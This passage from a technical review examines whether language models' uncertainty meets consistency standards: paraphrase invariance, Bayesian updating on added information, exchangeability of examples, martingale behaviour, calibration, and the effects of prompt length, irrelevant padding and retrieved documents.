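The between-prompt uncertainty of a set of paraphrases should therefore be zero. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applies the same rule to predictions by requiring the same probability for two questions that must have the same outcome. Next-token prediction does not guarantee this consistency, as the two ways of asking for Scotland's capital showed.

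Cox and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the answer to a question depends on its meaning, not its wording. When a model breaks the rule, they treat the average over paraphrases as the model's true answer distribution, assuming that every wording is equally likely. That assumption affects the result. In the earlier example, an answer had a probability of 0.9 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second. The average is 0.7 with equal weights, but 0.86 if nine in ten users choose the first wording.

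Psychologists who study human choice call this rule description invariance. People rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die, and many researchers have treated this as simply irrational. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that responding differently to logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if they are also information equivalent. This means that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) points out that speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full.

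A listener may be right to react to which of two equivalent descriptions a speaker chooses. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of new treatments are better than the standard one, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments but only 40% of the worse ones, and the death rate for the rest. By Bayes' rule, a patient who hears the survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better at 67%, while a patient who hears the death rate should put it at 25%. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but the doctor's choice between them is evidence about the treatment.

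The same can happen with a language model. "What number do I call, my mum has collapsed" and "What number do I call, my mom has collapsed" mean the same thing, but "mum" suggests the speaker is in Britain and "mom" suggests the United States, so the probabilities the model gives to 999 and 911 should change.

Wording can also be evidence about what kind of text comes next. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and some believed both. Each article had a single author, whose type was never stated in the text. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. To predict the rest of an article well, the network had to infer the author's likely type. Andreas sees no reason to expect that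 a model trained on such text will, as a whole, have one belief about a claim.

In symbols, if s stands for the kind of source,

p(a | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) p(a | x, s).

Suppose that reference works name Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time and casual chat does so 60% of the time. If a tidy question makes it 90% likely that the text is from a reference work rather than casual chat, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.92. If a hurried question makes it only 40% likely, the probability is 0.74. Both figures can be correct as predictions of text.

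I would not take this defence too far, and neither should a user: the capital of Australia is the same whoever asks. 

This defence explains why a text predictor's probabilities move, but someone who wants to know how far to trust the answer "Canberra" needs the probability that it is true. The defence also fits base models better than instruction-tuned ones, whose replies are all supposed to come from the same assistant. McKenzie and colleagues add that even when a choice of words carries information, it justifies a change in judgement only if the information supports that particular change. For an extra space before a question to justify a change in probabilities, it would have to be evidence for one answer over another, which is hard to believe.

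Fisher raises a different problem: an agent may not recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. For example, someone might be unsure whether 91 is prime but certain that 7 × 13 is not. Their probabilities differ because they have not worked out that 7 × 13 is 91, not because they disregard meaning. Paraphrase tests mostly avoid this problem by using simple rewordings.

### Adding relevant information

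Relevant information should make a consistent reasoner less uncertain on average, though not every time. Suppose a patient has either a common illness, with probability 90%, or a rare one, with probability 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A symptom occurs in 10% of patients with the common illness and 90% of patients with the rare one, so the chance of finding it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

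| Finding | Chance of the finding | Common illness | Rare illness | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom present | 18% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Symptom absent | 82% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.09 |

If the symptom is present, the reasoner is right to become more uncertain. But the average entropy after the examination is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095, or about 0.26 bits, which is lower than before.

This average is the conditional entropy of the answer A given the evidence E:

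H(A | E) = Σₑ p(e) H(A | E = e).

The average entropy after the finding is known can never exceed H(A), for the same reason that between-prompt uncertainty can never be negative. The earlier formula applies here, with the possible findings in place of the prompt versions and their probabilities as the weights. The pooled distribution is the original 90/10, because 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9. The fall of 0.21 bits is the mutual information between the illness and the finding, which is zero only if no finding changes the probabilities. An irrelevant sentence in a prompt should therefore have no effect on the entropy.

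The guarantee depends on each finding occurring as often as the reasoner expects. In a clinic where 60% of patients have the symptom, the same reasoner's average entropy would rise from 0.47 bits before the examination to 0.64 bits after it. Each update would still follow Bayes' rule, but the starting probabilities would be wrong for that clinic.

This assumption fits prompts especially poorly because people choose what to put in them. Patients mention the symptom that worries them and leave out the ones they don't have. If patients mention the symptom only when they have it, adding it to the prompt will raise the entropy to 1 bit every time. Omissions can be informative too, because if patients always report the symptom when they have it, a prompt that doesn't mention it should already lead to the 98.8% figure. A study that finds higher entropy after adding a fact to its prompts has therefore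 not shown that the model made an error.

A fairer test covers both outcomes. Paleka and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an event P, the probability of a second event Q, and the probability of P in each case, with and without Q. They then check whether

F(P) = F(P | Q) F(Q) + F(P | not Q) (1 − F(Q)),

where F is the model's forecast. This checks that the forecasts average out correctly and does not require any single one of them to become more certain.

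Added text can also change the question. Clarifications like those in the previous section narrow an ambiguous question to one reading. If the prompt adds an instruction to answer "according to the document", the correct answer becomes whatever the document states, even if it is false. In both cases, the entropies measured before and after the text is added may be for different questions.

### Reordering interchangeable examples

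A prompt may contain solved cases whose order has no meaning, such as the results of ten coin flips or the records of ten unrelated patients. Shuffling them should not change the prediction for the next case. The formal condition is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability:

p(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = p(z in any other order).

For three flips, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must be equally probable. The flips don't have to be independent. If nobody knows how biased the coin is, each head makes the next head more likely, but the order of past flips still doesn't matter.

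The probability of the next case given the examples is the probability of the examples and the next case together, divided by the probability of the examples alone. Reordering the examples changes neither of the two probabilities being divided, so it should not change the probability of the next case.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a company's drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished treatment. To decide whether to continue the trial, the company uses a language model to fill in the other 50 results. The forecast should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, because the trial's design makes that order irrelevant.

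Order sometimes matters, however. Examples may run from old to new or from easy to hard, and a later rule may replace an earlier one. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reset Qwen2.5-7B's position information at the start of each example, which hid the example's place in the list. On a task where order was irrelevant, this cut the variance between orders about 21-fold and barely affected prediction quality. On a task where the first example had a special role, the predictions became much worse. Averaging over orders would be a mistake in the second task, because order is part of the question.

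Chlon and colleagues also object that the standard is stricter than good prediction requires. They measure prediction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.8 with the examples in one order and 0.6 with them in another. The model fails the order test, but its average log loss is only 0.036 bits per prediction higher than if it had always given 0.7. Averaging its two probabilities gives 0.7 and removes this extra loss.

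With 256 examples of a yes-or-no process, the measured extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps probabilities above zero. Chlon and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction but not predictions that are nearly as good.

That is a reasonable defence of average performance, but it is less reassuring for anyone who acts on a single confidence score. Their theorem limits how far two orders can typically differ for a given loss, and at 0.020 bits the limit is about 17 percentage points. The real differences may be much smaller, but a low average loss does not rule out gaps large enough to move an answer across a threshold.

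### Predicting further ahead

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A consistent reasoner's probabilities behave this way because an agent that could predict the direction of its next change of belief should have made that change already (*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, 2026). He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this property by testing whether a model's present belief predicts the change that follows.

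A coin of unknown bias shows where the property comes from. Call the chance of heads θ, and let π(θ) describe how plausible each value is before any flips. Given θ, the flips are independent, so a particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability

∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ π(θ) dθ.

This formula depends only on the counts, so the sequence is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that under mild conditions any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden θ and then generated each item independently given θ.

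Now suppose the reasoner has seen n flips and wants to predict flip n + 2 without seeing flip n + 1. The martingale property takes two steps:

1. Average the prediction for flip n + 2 over both possible results of flip n + 1, weighted by their probabilities. By the ordinary rules of probability, this average is the chance of heads on flip n + 2 given only the first n flips.
2. Swap flips n + 1 and n + 2. Exchangeability means that this changes no probabilities, so the chance of heads on flip n + 2 equals the chance of heads on flip n + 1, which is the present prediction.

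If every value of θ is equally plausible at the start, the predicted chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, it is 8/12, or 0.667. Another head would raise it to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average is

(2/3) × (9/13) + (1/3) × (8/13) = 26/39 = 0.667.

The prediction will certainly move, but its expected movement is zero, and the same is true of the prediction for a flip much further ahead. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) gives the example of a model that simulates survey respondents one by one. Before the model generates any of them, its forecast for the 200th should be the same as for the 20th. If the forecasts drift as the model reads its own output, its predictions are changing on average even though it has received no new data.

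A predictor can pass this test and still be sensitive to order. For example, one predictor might always move 10% of the way towards the latest result. Starting at 0.5, it reaches 0.495 after a head and then a tail, but 0.505 after a tail and then a head. Its expected movement is zero at every step, so it satisfies the martingale property even though it fails the order test.

The property also requires different assumptions for different kinds of prediction. For a fixed fact, such as which illness a patient has, it holds for any evidence a consistent reasoner might receive. For successive items in a list, the items must be interchangeable or nearly so. Monthly temperatures don't meet this condition, because in spring a forecaster may well expect next month to be warmer than this one.

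Chat templates also complicate testing, because their markers may let a language model distinguish its own output from real data. Falck and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 generate one item at a time and placed each item in the user's part of the prompt, alongside the real observations.

Repeating a question can also cause problems, because in conversation a second request often suggests that the first answer was wrong. A model that reacts to this hint will change its answer in a predictable direction, even though the researcher meant to supply no evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, made that reading less likely by explicitly asking for a series of answers to one question. Even so, the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

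Falck and colleagues accept that a language model can satisfy the property only approximately. If it has a 1% chance of drifting at each step, it has a 63% chance of drifting at least once in a hundred steps. Drift within a few steps is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency than drift at the end of a long run.

### Consistency and calibration

A reasoner can meet all these standards and still be badly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes their tests for paraphrase and expected evidence. Its predictions would also not depend on the order of examples or drift over time. If 80% of the events happen, its forecasts are 30 points below the actual rate.

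A reasoner that learns from evidence can fail in the same way. Suppose the reasoner that started with 90% for the common illness and 10% for the rare one is used in a specialist clinic where half the patients have each. When the symptom is present, it gives the common illness a probability of 50%, although only 10% of such patients have it. When the symptom is absent, it gives 98.8%, although the true share is 90%. The reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its starting probabilities are wrong for these patients. More generally, Falck and colleagues note that a Bayesian reasoner's uncertainty is guaranteed to match its average error only on data that its starting assumptions would generate.

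Calibration does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose the right answer is yes for 70% of a set of questions. With one wording, a model gives yes a probability of 70% on every question. With another, it gives yes a probability of 100% when yes is right and 0% when it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet its probability for a single question can change from 70% to 0%. The same can happen if the prompts differ in the order of their examples. It can also happen if the first prompt contains an extra relevant document, in which case more information has made a calibrated model less certain about every question.

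In practice, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The less consistent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. This may be partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. On questions drawn from news articles, inconsistency on the paraphrase test alone correlated only weakly with Brier scores (0.13 and 0.24). Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree with one another made them more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

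## Specificity and length

A consistent reasoner responds to the information in a prompt, not its length. In language models, the effects of information and length are hard to separate because adding facts usually adds words. If answers become more uniform with a longer prompt, the cause could be either or both.

The property that matters here is informativeness, meaning how much task-relevant information a prompt contains, whatever its length. For example, "Name the capital of Georgia" is ambiguous because Georgia is both a country and a US state. "Name the capital of the country Georgia" is two words longer and removes the ambiguity. Adding a hundred words of unrelated text to the original prompt would make it much longer but leave it ambiguous.

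### The prompt-response concept model

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, offer a theory of how informativeness affects uncertainty. They define a concept as a task together with its attributes, such as the date, time and place of a meeting. Their prompt-response concept model then treats a language model as three mappings in a row:

1. The first takes the prompt to a prompt concept, which is the model's reading of the task and the facts that go with it.
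2. The second takes the prompt concept to a response concept, which is the content of the reply.
3. The third puts the response concept into words.

Suppose the prompt is "Write an email to schedule a meeting next Wednesday at 14:00". The first mapping identifies the task of scheduling a meeting, along with the day and time. The second determines what the email has to convey, and the third produces the email. The second and third mappings are random, so one reading of the prompt can lead to different content, and the same content can be worded differently. The three stages are an idealisation, and nobody has located them inside a network.

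The model includes four sources of uncertainty. The Georgia question again serves as an example, this time with invented numbers. The prompt leaves the two readings equally likely. Under either reading, the language model selects the right city 90% of the time and one particular wrong city 10%. It then uses one of two equally likely phrasings.

| Source | In the Georgia example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
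| Prompt underspecification | Country or state | 1.00 |
| Model quality | Right city or wrong city | 0.47 |
| Task variability | None, since each reading has one right answer | 0.00 |
| Semantic redundancy | "Tbilisi" or "It is Tbilisi" | 1.00 |

The total uncertainty is 2.47 bits. Adding "the country" to the prompt removes 1 bit, and an instruction to reply with the name alone removes another. The remaining 0.47 bits come from the model's unreliability. Task variability would matter for a prompt such as "Flip a fair coin", where the answer is random however good the model and the prompt are.

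### Does every added fact reduce uncertainty?

Write X for the prompt, U for the prompt concept, V for the response concept and Y for the reply. The prompt affects the reply only through U, and U affects it only through V. It follows that

H(Y | X) ≤ H(U | X) + H(V | U) + H(Y | V).

The terms on the right are underspecification, model quality, and a last term for both task variability and phrasing. Zhang and colleagues argue that each new attribute in the prompt narrows U, so the first term falls and reaches zero once the prompt fully specifies the task. They conclude in their main theorem that H(Y | X) strictly decreases as prompts become more informative. For a perfectly trained model and a task with one right answer, only the variety of phrasing would remain.

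A lower ceiling does not by itself force the entropy underneath it to fall. The proof therefore also compares a prompt X₁ with the same prompt plus a further piece of information X₂:

H(Y | X₁, X₂) ≤ H(Y | X₁).

By the rule from the previous section, this holds on average over the possible contents of the added text, so the theorem does not guarantee a decrease for each fact that a user adds.

The step from "never rises" to "strictly decreases" also has a gap. The proof sets H(Y | X) equal to the average of H(Y | U), but the correct identity has another term:

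H(Y | X) = H(Y | U) + I(Y; U | X),

where I is the mutual information between the reply and the prompt concept, given the prompt. Imagine a perfect model that answers the Georgia question with a bare city name. Once the reading is fixed, the answer is certain, so H(Y | U) is zero. The actual entropy is 1 bit, because the prompt doesn't settle the reading. The missing term is the uncertainty due to underspecification, which is the very thing the theorem is about.

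Adding information X₂ to a prompt X₁ lowers the entropy of the reply Y by I(Y; X₂ | X₁) on average. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the new information has no bearing on the reply. A fact can make the task more specific without lowering the average entropy. For instance, adding a meeting's room number to a prompt that asks for its date makes the description of the meeting more complete but should not change the answer.

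Zhang and colleagues accept that real models may not be perfectly trained, but expect better models to come closer. The comparison between X₁ and the longer prompt also requires the model's probabilities after every possible addition to average out to its probabilities before the addition. Real models can fail to meet this condition. For example, if a model gives 90/10 after a short prompt and 50/50 whichever way an added fact turns out, its average entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether facts make actual models more certain.

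### Removing facts from medical questions

The main experiment runs the theory backwards, by deleting information. Zhang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and removed growing fractions of the accompanying text in three ways:

- **Sentences:** they deleted whole sentences at random.
- **Attributes:** a language model first listed the key entities and events with the details that describe them, as exact quotations, and the researchers then deleted those details.
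- **Tokens:** they replaced random tokens with spaces.

They made each level's prompt by removing more from the previous level's prompt. They repeated the random selection with five seeds. For every version of a question they sampled 100 answers at temperature 1, computed the entropy of the chosen letters and averaged it over the questions. With four options and 100 samples, the shortfall described earlier is only about 0.02 bits, so undersampling is not a concern here.

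Accuracy fell steadily in every model under all three methods. Entropy rose in every model, and in the larger ones it never fell along the way. More accurate models generally had lower entropy, though the paper plots these results without listing values for each model. Gemma 2 27B given the full text was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini given 80% of it or less, although Zhang and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini more capable. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the much smaller Gemma 2 2B given the full text matched GPT-4o-mini given half of it.

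These results average over many questions and deletions, so they support the theorem in its average form but are weaker evidence about individual facts. Exam writers choose details that point towards one answer, so a detail that rightly increases doubt will be rarer than in a real patient's account. The experiment also can't separate the effect of information from the effect of length. Deleting sentences or attributes shortens the prompt, and replacing tokens with spaces leaves broken sentences that might confuse a model even if no important fact is missing.

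A smaller test shows more directly that content matters. For ten questions from RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and sampled 100 answers. For some questions, removing the same sentence strongly affected several models.

They also tried to separate how a model interprets a prompt from what it does next. Six models each described what 100 RACE questions were asking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the descriptions from 1 to 10. The researchers kept only the five questions that all six models described in equivalent terms every time they were asked, then sampled 500 answers to each.

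| Model | Description score | Accuracy on the five | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.0 | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.5 | 60% | 0.18 |

On one of the five questions, Qwen2 1.5B gave the same wrong answer all 500 times, so its entropy was zero. The table also gives reason to doubt that the description score measures the first mapping, since Gemma 2 27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo described questions worse than Llama 3 8B but answered them far more reliably. Perhaps the judge gave higher scores to well-written descriptions, or the three stages are less separate than in the theory, but five questions are too few to tell.

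Zhang and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2026, but the newest model they name in their entropy results is GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024.

### Longer prompts that add nothing

To separate the effect of length from that of information, Zhang and colleagues used a different task, in which an assistant writes about 100 words of free text encouraging a patient to do physical therapy after surgery. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and represented the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers. To measure how widely the replies spread, they added up the variance of each number across the replies and took the square root, which gives the total standard deviation. They also computed semantic entropy, which showed the same trends.

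GPT-4's replies to an empty prompt in October 2023 included text about travel to Mars and a letter of condolence. The replies varied less as the prompt described the task in more detail. Some additions to the therapy prompt made little difference, though, which the researchers attributed to the new sentences mostly repeating what the prompt already implied.

For the first length control, the researchers inserted up to six irrelevant sentences into a detailed therapy prompt. The sentences came from a reading comprehension dataset and covered topics such as Immanuel Kant, an Egyptian rice dish and sport in Melbourne. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies spread more widely than they did after the clean prompt. The spread dipped slightly at times as the number of sentences grew, but it never fell below its level for the clean prompt.

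The second control held length fixed, using five prompts with the same word count to within two words. One asked only for encouragement to do physical therapy, and the others added duties such as planning the patient's day, setting up the home and arranging transport. The spread increased with the number of duties. The prompts with more duties left out guidance on the original task, and a 100-word reply can't cover everything, so the model had more topics to choose from. The increase isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because a consistent reasoner would also find the reply harder to predict.

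The effect of the irrelevant sentences is harder to justify, because they should not change uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats them as separate concepts. A person who found a line about Melbourne in a set of instructions might well wonder whether it was there for a reason.

More recently, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured correctness instead of spread in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and had eight models answer each question 20 times with this padding and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on one of them, but most averages changed much less.

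Individual questions were less stable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the chance of a right answer rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points per question for GPT-5.5 and 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, after a correction for sampling noise. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the tenth of questions where the padding did most harm. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the changes in one model were uncorrelated on average with those in another.

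Average entropy could hide the same thing. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions. Padding lowers its chance of being right from 90% to 50% on the first question and raises it from 50% to 90% on the second. Average accuracy stays at 70% and average entropy at 0.73 bits, although accuracy and entropy have changed a lot on each question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that questions on which a model was already unsure tended to move more, but the correlation was only 0.21 and did not indicate the direction. The instability tended to grow with the length of the padding, and extra reasoning reduced it somewhat.

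Irrelevant text can also make a model express less doubt. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. This shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 43% on average and lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. To test whether the padding caused the shorter reasoning, they took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without padding in the prompt. With 16,000 tokens of padding, the share of continuations containing "maybe" fell from 23% to 9%, and the share that ended the reasoning rose from 21% to 46%. Irrelevant text thus widened the spread of replies in one experiment and reduced the signs of doubt in another. The findings don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and measures all differ, but neither supports a general rule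 that longer prompts make models more or less certain.

Studies of naturally occurring length found similar results. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of Greek exam questions, reports almost no correlation between question length and the confidence of models including Llama-3.1-70B. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023), an older study of five models with up to 30 billion parameters, found no correlation between prompt length and accuracy. Longer questions may contain more clues but also be harder, and these opposite effects could cancel out in the correlations.

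### Documents and distractors

Many products search a collection of documents and place the passages they find in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. One way to measure what a document contributes is to sample answers with and without it and compare the entropies:

ΔH = H(answers without the document) − H(answers with it).

*A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the difference between a model's entropy with and without a document. If both entropies are low, the model probably didn't need the document. If both are high, the document didn't help. A large drop in entropy with the document is harder to interpret, because a document can make a model certain of the wrong answer.

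In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a trustworthy document is added to the prompt. They tested the axioms on two models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, with ten answers to each question. The table gives the semantic entropy of Llama 2 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The documents came from a keyword search in the first four cases, and the researchers chose unrelated ones for the last. Their formula for semantic entropy differs from the one given earlier, so only the direction of change is comparable.

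| Answer and document | Entropy should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, document supports it | fall | 3.78 | 3.21 |
| Same answer, document contradicts it | rise | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| Wrong answer becomes right | fall | 4.89 | 3.02 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | rise | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| Same answer, document unrelated | stay level | 3.90 | 4.32 |

Entropy fell in all four cases with retrieved documents, including the two where it should have risen. The second row is harder to interpret because the researchers counted any unchanged wrong answer as contradicting the document, and some of those documents may not have mentioned the point. They got similar results when they used an entailment model to compare each document with the answer.

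The fourth axiom is demanding because a reasoner that misreads a document and changes its answer does not know it has made a mistake, so it can't be expected to become less certain every time. The axiom makes sense for a score meant to predict errors, but violating it does not prove that the model's probabilities are inconsistent.

Unrelated documents raised Llama 2's entropy when it kept its answer, as the table shows. But its average entropy over all questions fell from 4.86 to 4.37, so the fall must come from the questions on which it changed its answer. Mistral-7B's average fell from 5.66 to 3.73 with an unrelated document and to 3.26 with a relevant one. Entropy might fall because a model settles on the same refusal every time, for example, or on the same name from the document, but the averages don't show which.

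Soudani and colleagues improved the uncertainty scores by multiplying them by a factor that is smaller when the document supports the answer. When they used a separate fact-checking model to judge support, the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The original entropy evidently did not reflect some of the information in the prompt.

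False passages can lower entropy more than other passages do. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 5,008 questions with one of ten retrieved passages at a time. The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.76 bits after passages that two other models judged misleading and 1.92 bits after the rest. The rest included both unhelpful and supporting passages, so the gap does not show that false passages make the model more certain than true ones.

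It does cause trouble for systems that keep whichever answer has the lowest entropy. In this test, that rule picked a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice, though the answers were still better on average than those from the search engine's top passage. Hsu and colleagues then trained a short text, the same for every question, to go between the passage and the question and raise entropy only after misleading passages. Adding it cut the rate of misleading picks to 26.0%. The text contained no facts about any of the questions, so a prompt can usefully change a model's entropy without becoming more informative about the question.

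How often added text leads a model to a wrong answer depends on the model and the kind of text. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that each had answered correctly without any added text. A false statement on the subject led them to the wrong answer it suggested 75% of the time. A true statement that did not apply to the question did so 29% of the time. OLMo-2-13B raised that second average with a rate of 73%, while the other five models ranged from 16% to 26%. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading misleading passages. About 60% of the answers repeated the name planted in the passage, and 4% were correct.

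Following a false document can be reasonable if documents are usually reliable. Being misled by a true statement about something else is harder to defend, since the model only has to recognize that the statement doesn't apply. Larger models may not be better at this. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly text in the prompt shifts a model's predictions towards the words in that text. Among Pythia base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, false statements had a weaker effect on the larger models, but irrelevant or random text had a stronger one.

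Stated confidence has similar problems. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages were irrelevant, or on the right topic but unhelpful, average confidence went up. When they supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, even though two passages now contradicted the first. ECE rose by 32% in one model and 35% in the other. A consistent reasoner that trusted all three passages equally would have become much less sure of the right answer. If it had switched to the wrong answer, its confidence would still have reflected the conflict.

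### Context length and prediction loss

Research on next-token prediction offers a more general account of why extra text can either help or hurt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, start from a model's average log loss on the next token, also called cross-entropy loss. If the model can see the previous l tokens, its loss splits into two parts:

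loss(l) = H(P, Pₗ) + D(Pₗ, Qₗ).

Here P is the true distribution of text, Pₗ is the best possible prediction from l tokens and Qₗ is the model's prediction. The first part is the loss of an ideal predictor, which falls as l grows because more text provides more information. The second is the model's distance from that ideal. Shi and colleagues argue that this distance grows with l because the ideal predictor becomes more complex and harder to imitate. At some length this growth outweighs the benefit of more text, and the total loss starts to rise.

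They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 on 200 to 750 million tokens and found such a best length for each amount of data, with more data giving a longer best length. On some tests of long prompts, most of the finished Qwen3 models they tried were also most accurate at an intermediate length. In terms of the prompt-response concept model, the assumption of perfect training removes the second part of the loss and leaves only the benefit of information.

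A model's loss can be high even when its entropy is low. Suppose a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and the second comes next. The entropy of its prediction is 0.08 bits, but its loss on that token is 6.64 bits. A longer prompt can therefore make a model more certain while making its predictions worse. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study the gap between a model's entropy on its own text and its loss on human text in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They cite earlier findings that entropy per token rises as a model writes more, but those findings concern the length of the output, not the prompt.

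### Uncertainty about model rankings

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) analysed about 55,000 comparisons in which people chose between the replies of two models. It estimated how the ranking of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, changes with prompt length, and put a 95% confidence set around each rank. These sets measure uncertainty about the ranking, not the models' uncertainty about their own answers. They were narrow for short prompts and widened for long ones, until the data no longer supported a clear order among several of the models.

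These confidence sets describe how unsure the evaluator is about which model people prefer. They could arise even if each model always gave the same reply to a given prompt with full confidence. More human comparisons on long prompts would tend to narrow them, even if none of the models changed.

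## Prompts that leave the answer open

If relevant information lowers uncertainty on average, a model should be less certain when the prompt lacks it, especially when many answers remain possible. Testing this requires an independent measure of how open the answer is. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a lucky guess at an unanswerable question still counts as correct.

### Three kinds of open prompt

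| Kind | Example | What would settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "Who won the race?" | Which race the user means |
| Underspecified request | "Write a function that returns the maximum value in a list", where the list mixes numbers and text | A choice about what to compare |
| Missing evidence | A question about a passage whose key sentence someone has deleted | The deleted sentence |

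A consistent reasoner treats these prompts differently. For the ambiguous question, it assigns each possible race a probability based on how likely the user is to mean it. For the deleted sentence, it assigns probabilities to what the sentence might have contained. For the request for a function, there may be nothing to be uncertain about, since any sensible choice will do unless the user has an unstated preference.

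Papers use these terms differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a clear problem "underspecified" when it lacks the facts needed to solve it, which the table lists as missing evidence. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguity as one form of underspecification. The distinction is still useful because a missing fact is harder to notice than an ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request can be found in its text, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, and a model can assume a value and answer confidently.

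*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed information from requests to deep research agents, which search for sources and write reports. Most often, the agents answered without acknowledging that anything was missing. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking the user.

### A task with measurable ambiguity

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) studies a task in which evidence is missing but researchers can calculate how open the answer is. A model sees a few points (x, y) from an unknown function and predicts y at other values of x. Engineers use predictions like these to choose which expensive experiment to run next, so they need to know where the predictions are unreliable.

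The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw many functions at random from a known family, such as bell curves with different centres and widths.
2. Keep only those that pass through the observed points, within a small tolerance.
3. At each x, compute the variance of the values that the remaining functions take. Call this v(x).

The variance v(x) is large where the surviving functions disagree and near zero at the observed points. It depends on the chosen family of functions and on how they are randomly drawn, so it measures the true ambiguity only under those choices.

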